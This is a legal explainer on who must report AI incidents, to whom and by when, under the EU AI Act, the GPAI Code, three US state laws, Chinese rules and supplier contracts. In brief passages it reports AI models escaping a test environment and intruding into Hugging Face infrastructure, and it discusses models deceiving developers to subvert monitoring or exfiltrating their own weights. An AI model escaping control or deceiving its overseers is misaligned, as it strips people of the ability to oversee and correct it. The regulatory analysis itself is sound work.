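The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance rules, which allow it to order the withdrawal or recall of a product that presents a serious risk. The vendor will often need more than seven days to find the root cause, so the authority may have to act on an incomplete report. Under the draft guidance, the provider should answer the authority within 24 hours during this period.

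If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to report a serious incident to the provider, the importer or distributor, and the authority. An importer brings a non-EU company's system into the EU, and a distributor resells a system within it. A bank that buys directly from an EU vendor has no importer or distributor to notify, so it informs the vendor and then the authority.

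Since the draft guidance gives the deployer only 24 hours, the authority may hear from the bank two weeks before the vendor has to file. A vendor that waits until day 15 should expect the authority to already know about the incident and when the bank reported it to the vendor.

Article 26(5) also covers an earlier stage, when the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The deployer must then tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to a duty to report near misses. It also lets the bank raise its suspicion about twelve applicants without first proving a large-scale infringement.

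The draft guidance also passes the provider's duties to a deployer that gets no answer within 24 hours, which can leave the deployer little time. Suppose the bank identifies a widespread infringement at 10:00 on a Monday and uses the full 24 hours before writing to the vendor:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The bank identifies the incident |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The bank writes to the vendor |
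| Wednesday, 10:00 | The vendor hasn't answered, so the bank takes on the provider's duties |
| Wednesday, midnight at the end of the day | The two-day limit ends |

The bank has 14 hours left to prepare a report that it expected the vendor to write. If it had written to the vendor on Monday morning, it would have had 38 hours. It can describe the harm, save its own records and stop using the tool, but it can't investigate or correct software that it doesn't control, so its first report will almost certainly be incomplete.

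The draft doesn't specify whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer. Deployers would be safer assuming that it doesn't, since a ticket number doesn't show that anyone at the vendor has read the message.

### When other EU law already requires a report

Article 73(9) requires providers of Annex III systems to report only infringements of fundamental rights if they already have an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices and their safety components, and each member state chooses the authority that receives those reports.

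If an AI medical device misses a tumour and the patient is harmed, medical-device law sets the manufacturer's reporting duty. If the device systematically misses tumours in patients of one ethnic group, the manufacturer may also have to report an infringement of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the AI Act. The two reports may go to different authorities.

| System | What the provider reports under Article 73 |
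|---|---|
| Hiring tool from a software vendor | All four harms |
| Credit-scoring tool that a bank built for itself | Infringements of fundamental rights; DORA covers major technology incidents |
| Medical device | Infringements of fundamental rights; medical-device law covers the rest |
| Toy or lift with high-risk AI | All four harms, possibly in addition to a report under product law |
| Car, aircraft or industrial machine | Nothing; the law for that product applies |

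Industrial machines are in the last row because the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to the group that has its own rules in the 2026 amendments. The draft guidance predates this change and still lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The bank's duties under DORA don't reduce what the vendor has to report about the hiring tool, because Article 73(9) depends on the provider's own duties and the vendor isn't a financial company.

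The draft guidance doesn't keep to this distinction for critical infrastructure. It concludes that AI systems in energy, water and transport require an Article 73 report only for infringements of fundamental rights, because those sectors are subject to NIS2 and to a separate directive on the resilience of critical services. One of its examples is a system that cuts power to low-income areas first. But a small software company that sells such a system to an electricity supplier may not be subject to either directive. Under the wording of Article 73(9), that company would still have to report all four harms, and the Act should prevail over the guidance.

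It is also doubtful whether those duties are equivalent. NIS2 mostly concerns compromised data and interrupted services. If an AI system opens the wrong gas valve and kills a technician without interrupting the supply, NIS2 might not require a report. If the final guidance keeps the draft's approach, the provider might not have to report the death under the AI Act either. That approach would also leave few incidents subject to the two-day limit for irreversible disruptions, even though the draft explains at length when a disruption is irreversible.

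One incident can still require reports under several laws. The draft mentions overlaps with the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act but leaves the details to later guidance.

### Fines

Article 99(4) of the Act, whose amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The fines are for breaches of listed duties, which include the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not the duties under Article 73.

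Each member state therefore sets its own penalty for a provider that fails to report. A deployer that doesn't tell the provider about a serious incident could face a higher maximum fine than a provider that doesn't tell the authority. An authority could still fine a provider under Article 99(4) for having no procedures for reporting serious incidents, which high-risk providers must include in their quality management systems.

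The AI Office has broader powers over the providers it supervises. Under the 2026 amendments, it can impose the Article 99(4) fines for a breach of any applicable provision, including those the article does not list. A model developer that failed to report an incident with its own hiring tool could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, while the maximum for an independent vendor would depend on national law.

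### Getting the facts from the model developer

Article 73 applies to the provider of the high-risk system. A model developer that only supplies a general-purpose model to the vendor has no duty under that article, even if its update caused the harm. Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report to the AI Office, but the vendor must still file its own report.

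To investigate the skewed shortlists, the vendor would need to learn several things from the developer:

- which version of the model answered the bank's requests on which dates, and what had changed
- whether the developer had tested the new version for differences between age groups
- whether other customers had complained of similar results
- how long the old version would remain available

The vendor could do part of the work alone by sending the same CVs to both versions, changing only the dates that reveal an applicant's age, and comparing the rankings. This would be good evidence of a causal link, but it is possible only while the developer still offers the old version. The developer can retire that version on schedule without breaking Article 73, because the ban on altering the system during an investigation binds the provider of the hiring tool. The vendor should therefore ask the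 developer, on the day it first suspects a problem, to preserve both versions.

Article 25(4) gives the vendor some help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider's duties include the Article 73 investigation, so the agreement should cover incidents. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to the supplies that need such an agreement. They also made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to the €15 million or 3% fine. Like the deployer's duties, Article 25 applies from December 2027 for Annex III systems.

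Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need an agreement unless they supply a general-purpose model. It isn't clear how a vendor that downloads an open general-purpose model would get an agreement, since it usually has only a standard licence and may never have spoken to the developer.

Article 25(4) also doesn't set a deadline for a supplier to answer. A developer that signs no agreement risks a fine, but if it signs one that promises "reasonable assistance" and then takes three weeks to identify the model version, it may have broken neither the agreement nor the Act, even though the vendor's 15-day deadline will have passed.

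## Reports owed by developers of the most capable models

Developers that only supply a model to a vendor don't report under Article 73, but those with the most capable models have separate reporting duties. In the EU, they report serious incidents to the AI Office. In the US, they report to state agencies. Only California requires this so far, but New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. China has required reports on generative AI since 2023, mostly about illegal content.

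### Models with systemic risk

The EU duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must come from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through either the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

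The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, because capabilities are hard to measure. A provider can contest the presumption. The US state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would normally fall under the EU duty but not under California's.

The vendor in the hiring example hasn't trained a model, so it has none of these duties. In New York and Illinois, a vendor that adapts someone else's frontier model with further training probably isn't covered by the law either, unless it uses that much computing power itself.

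### The Code of Practice's deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't specify a deadline in days, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does for its signatories.

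| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The others still have to report incidents without undue delay, and the AI Office would probably be suspicious of a report that came much later than the Code allows.

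The Code's deadlines are similar to those in Article 73 but don't always match them. Once Article 73 covers hiring tools, the vendor would have two days to report if the skewed shortlists amounted to a widespread infringement. The developer would have fifteen days, because the Code has no shorter deadline for widespread infringements. The vendor's first report may therefore be due well before the developer's.

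Under the Code, the clock also starts later, on the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be some time after it hears of the harm. A developer might read in a newspaper that a bank's hiring tool rejected older applicants without knowing whose model the tool used. The vendor knows from the outset, so a message from the vendor will often start the developer's clock. The same limits apply if the developer has no proof but suspects a causal link between its model and the harm "with reasonable likelihood". The Code also allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

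A developer whose weights were stolen could argue that it has nothing to report until the theft leads to one of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading. The argument is weak for a signatory, because the Code expressly lists theft of weights, and the five-day limit would have little purpose if it applied only after the theft had also led to a harm such as a death or the wrecking of a power station. The argument is stronger for a developer that hasn't signed the Code, since only the Act binds it.

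The Code's wording on weights covers access as well as transfer, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. A developer that counts as a cloud provider may also have to send an early warning under NIS2 within 24 hours, four days before its report of the breach to the AI Office is due.

### Updates and the final report

The first report can omit the root-cause analysis and any patterns from monitoring. If the developer doesn't yet know other information the Code specifies, such as who the victims are, it says so in the report.

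After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days after that. For example, a developer that files its first report on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 70 owes updates by days 33 and 61, and the final report by day 130.

An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to remedy the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Since the developer decides when it has done enough, it largely controls the date of the final report. The updates due every four weeks give it some reason not to leave the case open indefinitely.

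A developer can put several similar incidents from within the reporting period in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must keep its records for at least five years. The draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) doesn't cover these reports, so the AI Office may interpret terms such as "irreversible" differently.

### The reporting template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow the Code's list. act legal would expect a field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the final one, but the template has none. Until the Commission adds one, developers should put this information in the report's title, along with the date of the first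 report.

The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with data-breach notices under the GDPR, which don't automatically lead to penalties, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. The Twitter case is a reason for some caution, since the company's own notification form prompted the inquiry. A developer should expect the AI Office to use the dates and facts in a report, even if reporting itself doesn't count against the developer.

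According to act legal, the Commission is also concerned that much of the evidence will have disappeared by the time a developer learns of an incident. Companies overwrite logs, and information about the lead-up is often spread across several teams. The Commission therefore considers it essential that developers collect this information continuously, not just once something goes wrong. This matters even more in a supply chain, where the developer may hear of the incident weeks after the vendor's customer does.

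### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It would be a near miss, for example, if an AI agent sent a command to shut down a hospital's power supply and an engineer canceled the command in time.

The developer doesn't have to report such an event on its own. The Code's commitment on incident reporting mentions near misses only as part of the information about a serious incident that did happen. The developer must then describe any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. If another agent cut off a hospital's power a month later, the developer would have to report the cancelled command as part of that pattern. Elsewhere the Code gives near misses as a possible reason for a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report on the model.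 The AI Office might hear of the cancelled command that way, but otherwise it would hear of it only after the harm.

### How vendors and deployers can report upstream

Signatories must look for incidents beyond their own logs by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for vendors, companies that modify the model, users and other outsiders to report incidents to the developer or the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available".

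Those last two words weaken the measure, because a developer with no such channel could claim it has nothing to tell anyone, though it would still have to make reporting easier in some way. A developer that sells through cloud hosts may not know who its vendors are, so it would be sensible to publish an address for incident reports in the model's public documentation and have someone read the messages, including at weekends.

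The Code expressly leaves the vendor's own reporting duty under Article 73 intact.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reviewed the leading developers and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may still have had internal processes, but vendors couldn't use them without knowing about them. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call, and that it could roll back a model worldwide.

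### What changed in August 2026

The duty to report has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine a developer for breaking it. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request information and documents, evaluate models and require measures to reduce risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

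The AI Office intends to use these powers sparingly. It had already been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and prefers to check compliance this way. The European Commission says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the dialogues will continue and the formal powers are for cases where talking isn't enough. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes an official as saying that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe's response to an intrusion by AI models that July, describing it as "silence".

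The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the office now expects developers to have their documents ready. Article 55 covers model evaluation, risk reduction and cybersecurity as well as incident reporting, so the additional questions may not all have concerned incidents.

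The AI Office also opened a dedicated channel for vendors that build on general-purpose models. They can use it to report alleged infringements by the model's developer, and the office will treat the information confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel is for complaints rather than emergencies. A vendor could use it, for example, after telling a developer about a serious incident and later discovering that the developer had never reported it.

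### One definition in three US states

California, New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, lists:

- access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
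- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Lost share value doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

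These conditions exclude nearly everything that went wrong in the hiring example. Age bias and stolen CVs are not critical safety incidents, and the theft of the model's weights is one only if someone is hurt as a result. None of the laws defines "loss of control", so it is unclear whether an AI agent that ignores an instruction and causes one injury qualifies.

The laws also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm. A developer could argue that a fault in the vendor's product was the cause, and the vendor may be the only one with the evidence to show otherwise.

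### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two laws take effect a year later.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
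| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
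| Annual summaries of incidents begin | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Unlike the ordinary report, the 24-hour notice must go to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as a separate notice, so a developer should send the ordinary report as well. The 24-hour deadline applies only while the model still poses a danger. If the model has already caused a death but poses no further risk, the ordinary deadline applies.

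New York's two starting points could cause disputes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows 72 hours from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred, or from when it learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A developer would usually reach the second point first, but might claim that it could wait for the determination. This reading would let it delay the report by delaying the determination, so it is safer to count from the earlier date. Illinois avoids the problem by counting only from reasonable belief.

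From January 2027, California's 15-day deadline will matter less to developers that operate nationwide. If such a developer forms a reasonable belief at noon on Monday 1 February that it has lost control of a model and that someone has died, it must report to Illinois and New York by noon on Thursday. It could wait until 16 February to report to California, but it would already have had to report the same facts to the other two states.

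All three states require a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. Their reporting forms will also include a question about whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Follow-up reports are optional, as a developer that learns more "may" amend its report, and the states have no equivalent of the EU's four-weekly updates.

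Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates. Illinois is also stricter in that it will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The audit covers the developer's published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

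### Secrecy and federal substitutes

All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or a vendor can't obtain one by request. The agencies can pass reports to other parts of government, but California and Illinois require officials to first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York leaves this to the office's discretion.

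The annual summaries will contain anonymised and aggregated information. If California received only one or two reports in a year, it might have to omit most details to avoid identifying the company.

A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal rule instead. Each state can designate federal reporting requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer that declares that it intends to follow them counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. California can designate a federal rule even if it doesn't require reports to the state. New York must still receive a copy of the report at the same time as the federal authorities, and Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

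### Pressure to change the laws since July 2026

New York finalized the text of its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its law on 6 July. Later that month, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of the AI model host Hugging Face, and attention turned to California.

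SB 53 didn't cover the intrusion, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Brandon Pho, September 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that leaving out such incidents was a mistake. OpenAI had asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Jackson Chen, 2026).

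On 18 November, the Governor of California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California's rules are under revision, so a developer should check the current text before relying on the fifteen-day deadline or the four-part definition.

### China's duties

China's rules are older and concern different harms. Under Article 14 of its 2023 measures on generative AI services, a provider that finds illegal content must promptly remove it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. It must also report users who misuse the service. The Future of Life Institute notes that Article 14 isn't directly tied to catastrophic risks. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, require providers to keep records and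 make "timely" reports to the authorities, including the internet regulator.

Neither rule sets a deadline in hours. Reports under them would typically concern banned text or images rather than a model that injured someone or escaped its developer's control. The measures also require providers to open a channel for users' complaints (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*), so information can pass from users to the provider and then to the state.

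### Does the developer have to warn its customers?

None of these laws requires a developer to notify the vendors and deployers that use its model when it reports an incident.

| Law | Closest duty in the text |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Tell vendors and users how they can report incidents to the developer or the authorities |
| SB 53 | Notify a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
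| RAISE Act | The same, though the new office can add reporting or publication requirements |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as SB 53 |
| China's 2023 measures | Correct the model and report to the authorities |

The AI Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document certain information and supply it to the companies that build on the model. If an incident revealed a serious limitation, the provider might have to update those documents. But this duty has no incident deadline, and an update in a long technical file is easier to miss than a direct warning.

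New York has the clearest route to a stronger rule. Its new office can consider further requirements to report or publish information after a critical safety incident, which could include a public notice for customers. In the EU, the AI Office could require a developer to reduce risk by warning customers, but only once the office learns of the incident.

Vendors and banks can't rely on the authorities to warn them, because the state laws provide for sharing reports with other government bodies but not with them. A hospital in California might use a model for months after its developer reported that the model was deceiving the developer's staff, and learn of the report only as part of an anonymised total.

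The secrecy rules restrict what the agencies release from their own files. A developer can still warn its customers by sending every vendor the same plain description on the day it files. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have signed an agreement through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information with each other on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Under that agreement, a rival could hear of a flaw before a customer does, though the Future of Life Institute found the details of the agreement's use unclear.

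### Narrow and wide thresholds

One argument for a narrow reporting duty is that each report takes time from the people dealing with the incident and from the officials who must read it. New York will charge large developers for the running costs of its new office, so they would also pay for any extra staff needed to read reports. If every odd output led to a report, officials might overlook the few that mattered. A vague duty with a million-dollar penalty would make this worse, because lawyers would advise filing whenever there was doubt.

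For companies that earn billions, the need for secrecy is a better argument against reporting near misses than cost is. A useful report explains how someone almost bypassed a model's safeguards, and the developer may not have fixed the weakness yet. The more of these reports an agency holds, the more attractive its files are to attackers. The records exemptions protect the reports from public requests but not from theft.

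Supporters of a broad reporting duty want authorities to learn about failures before people are hurt. The state definition mostly requires an injury or a catastrophe, so reports usually arrive too late to prevent the harm they describe. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that sufficiently complex systems will inevitably have severe accidents over time. If that is true of AI, authorities need to study small failures, because there will be few large ones to learn from and each will do great harm.

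Experience in aviation suggests that reports from vendors and deployers could fill gaps in AI incident reporting. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the agency's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system, but the others filled gaps. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources.

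Near misses are much harder to identify in AI than in aviation. A bird strike leaves a dent, but it is hard to decide whether a dangerous answer that the user ignored came close to causing a serious incident. Mandatory reporting of near misses would need a tighter definition of the term than the Code's.

Wei and Heim suggest that separate reporting systems could avoid part of this dispute, with a narrow mandatory duty for grave incidents and a protected voluntary channel for near misses. Few systems are good at both learning from incidents and holding companies responsible for them, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The state laws have only begun to separate the two. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models, but the incidents must still meet the same definition.

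The EU may also need to clarify its reporting threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

The narrow threshold is hardest to defend for stolen model weights. Such thefts should be rare and fairly easy to define, so requiring developers to report them would produce few needless reports. A developer can't recall a stolen copy the way it can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, and the harm may come months later when the thief uses it. The Code gives a developer five days to report the theft, while the three state laws don't require a report until the theft leads to an injury or a catastrophe.

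## Putting notice periods into contracts

The laws above mostly set deadlines for reports to authorities. EU law usually requires companies to notify each other without undue delay, and the frontier-model laws don't require a developer to warn its customers. A vendor that wants its model developer to notify it of incidents within a fixed number of hours has to get that deadline into a contract.

### Laws that require contract terms

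Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between a controller and its processor. The processor must agree to help the controller with breach notices and must impose the same data-protection obligations on its sub-processors. The article doesn't require a deadline in hours, but the EDPB recommends that the contract include one and name a contact point.

Under DORA, a bank's contract for technology services must oblige the supplier to help with any incident related to the service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set notice periods and require the supplier to warn the bank of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet the agreed service levels.

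The hiring tool probably doesn't support a critical function, so DORA would give the bank a right to the vendor's help but not a notice period. A model that screens card payments for fraud probably does support a critical function. If an update made that model block twice as many genuine payments, the vendor would have to warn the bank provided the service levels cover error rates, but many cover only uptime.

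Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but leaves the details to the companies. The European Commission's text of the article allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms. The office also planned 2026 guidelines on value-chain responsibilities, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

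Schnurr argues that Article 25(4) should bind a supplier only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, companies that sell general digital services could acquire duties for high-risk systems because of uses they had never heard of. He would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, but the exclusion wouldn't release a supplier that already had such a contract and had knowingly accepted the high-risk use, for example by marketing its product for that use.

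Under this proposal, when a developer's model reaches the vendor through a cloud host, the host would have obligations to the vendor under Article 25(4), but the developer would not. The host would have to get the facts from the developer under their own contract. Schnurr acknowledges that the article says little about these upstream contracts and asks for guidance on them. His proposal is practical for routine documents, but it leaves the vendor dependent on the host in an emergency. Microsoft, which sells model access as a cloud host, was one of the companies that gave support or input to the CERRE project, although CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.

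### What four suppliers promise

The public terms of two model developers and two cloud hosts show what a customer gets without negotiating. These terms are in Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the Google Cloud addendum and the April 2025 edition of Microsoft's addendum. Microsoft's *GDPR Breach Notification* adds an outer limit for the Azure cloud service.

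| Supplier | What counts as an incident | When the supplier notifies the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A breach of its security that affects the customer's personal data | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours of becoming aware |
| OpenAI | A breach of security that affects personal data it handles for the customer, including at its sub-processors | Without undue delay after becoming aware |
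| Google Cloud | A breach of its security that affects any customer data on systems it controls | Promptly and without undue delay after becoming aware |
| Microsoft | A breach of security that affects customer data or personal data while Microsoft processes it | Promptly and without undue delay; for Azure, within 72 hours of declaring a breach |

Azure's 72-hour deadline resembles the GDPR's, but the clock starts when Microsoft declares a breach rather than when it becomes aware of one. If its staff become aware on Monday and declare the breach on Wednesday, a notice on Saturday can still meet the deadline. Microsoft also makes an exception if it believes that notifying one customer would increase the risk to others. Its promise to act without undue delay still applies, but that is harder to enforce than a fixed deadline.

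The promise also depends on where the vendor buys the model. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* explains that customers who use Claude through another company's platform are subject to that platform's terms. A vendor that switches from Anthropic's own API to a cloud host could therefore lose the 48-hour limit without noticing, since the model and its answers stay the same.

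None of the four definitions covers harmful model behaviour, a faulty update or a withdrawn model. If a new version skews the hiring tool's shortlists, no one has breached the developer's security, so the developer owes no notice under these addenda. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for checking whether outputs suit its use. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the contract for convenience, but can suspend access at once for reasons such as an attack on the service or a legal ban. It promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension, so the vendor might first learn of a suspension when its own product stops working.

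Developers usually announce model retirements in advance in their technical documentation, but an announcement doesn't keep the old version available for a vendor that is still investigating a harmful update.

OpenAI asks for more from its suppliers than it promises its customers. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires suppliers to give written notice within 48 hours of becoming aware of an actual or suspected incident, including one that disrupts the availability of OpenAI's data. Suppliers must also give advance notice of any material change that could affect the security or availability of that data. If these terms applied to Mixpanel, it had until 11 November 2025 to send its first notice. OpenAI can't easily argue that 48 hours is impossible for a technology supplier, so a vendor negotiating with OpenAI could start by asking for the same terms.

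The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) come closer to covering safety failures. A supplier that has reason to think its system no longer meets the agreed requirements must immediately correct it and inform the public body that bought it. The requirements include accuracy and measures against bias, so the skewed shortlists could qualify. The clauses don't set a number of hours for the notice, and the Commission describes them as a working document, not its official position. They also apply only between a vendor and a public deployer, so they don't cover notice from a developer to a vendor.

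### Choosing the trigger and the deadline

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for "undue delay". A company with thousands of customers may need days to find out whose data an intruder copied, and a short fixed limit could make it send a vague warning to all of them. The phrase can also require faster action than a fixed limit. If a developer knows within an hour that its model is recommending fatal doses of a drug, waiting until a 48-hour deadline is plainly an undue delay. But a customer can prove a missed 48-hour deadline with two timestamps, while it might need a lawsuit to prove that a delay was undue. Anthropic's wording combines a fixed limit with "undue delay" and is the best of the four.

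Deciding whether to require notice of suspected events is harder. A large supplier's monitors produce many false alarms, and a customer that receives a warning every week will stop reading the warnings. But if the supplier waits for confirmation, the customer loses days in which it could have switched off a feature or saved its logs. The contract could require notice when the supplier has opened a formal investigation and hasn't ruled out within 24 hours that the customer is affected. Such a notice wouldn't normally start the bank's 72-hour notification period under the GDPR.

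Developers will resist a duty to report every harmful output, because a general-purpose model gives some wrong answers every minute. A vendor can meet that objection by tying the duty to the developer's own decisions and findings. The developer would have to notify the vendor when it:

- rolls back, restricts or withdraws a model version for safety reasons
- switches off or loses a safeguard that customers rely on
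- confirms that a version makes significantly more errors, or treats a group of people worse, than the one before
- reports an incident with the model to an authority

These events are fairly rare, and the developer will have a record of each. The last one would also make up for the lack of a legal duty to warn customers.

The vendor should also ask for advance notice of new versions. Many APIs let customers choose between a dated version and a name that always points to the latest one. If a vendor uses the latter, the model may change overnight without the vendor doing anything, and the vendor then has no obvious date of change to compare with the date of the first complaints.

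### Subcontractors, contacts and remedies

A notice deadline in a supplier's contract doesn't automatically bind its subcontractors. Anthropic requires its sub-processors to accept obligations "substantially as protective" as its own, and OpenAI requires comparable ones, but neither requirement guarantees the same number of hours. Under both companies' addenda, the supplier's deadline runs from when the supplier itself learns of the incident, so a sub-processor that stays silent for a week delays the notice by a week. A customer could ask that the contract treat a subcontractor's knowledge as the supplier's. If the supplier refuses, the customer can ask what deadline each subcontractor has and add it to the supplier's.

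A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Microsoft can deliver notices by any means it chooses, and the customer alone is responsible for keeping its contact details current. For Office 365, Microsoft posts breach notices in an online message centre and lets the customer name a privacy contact. Anthropic can send notices by email or through a dashboard. If the address on file belongs to the employee who opened the account years ago, the supplier may meet its deadline without anyone at the vendor reading the notice.

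It is safer to give the vendor a shared mailbox and a telephone number that someone answers at night and at weekends, and to test both twice a year. The vendor should provide the same in return. A bank that discovers harm on a Saturday needs to reach a person at the vendor, especially since the draft guidance on Article 73 gives the vendor only 24 hours to answer.

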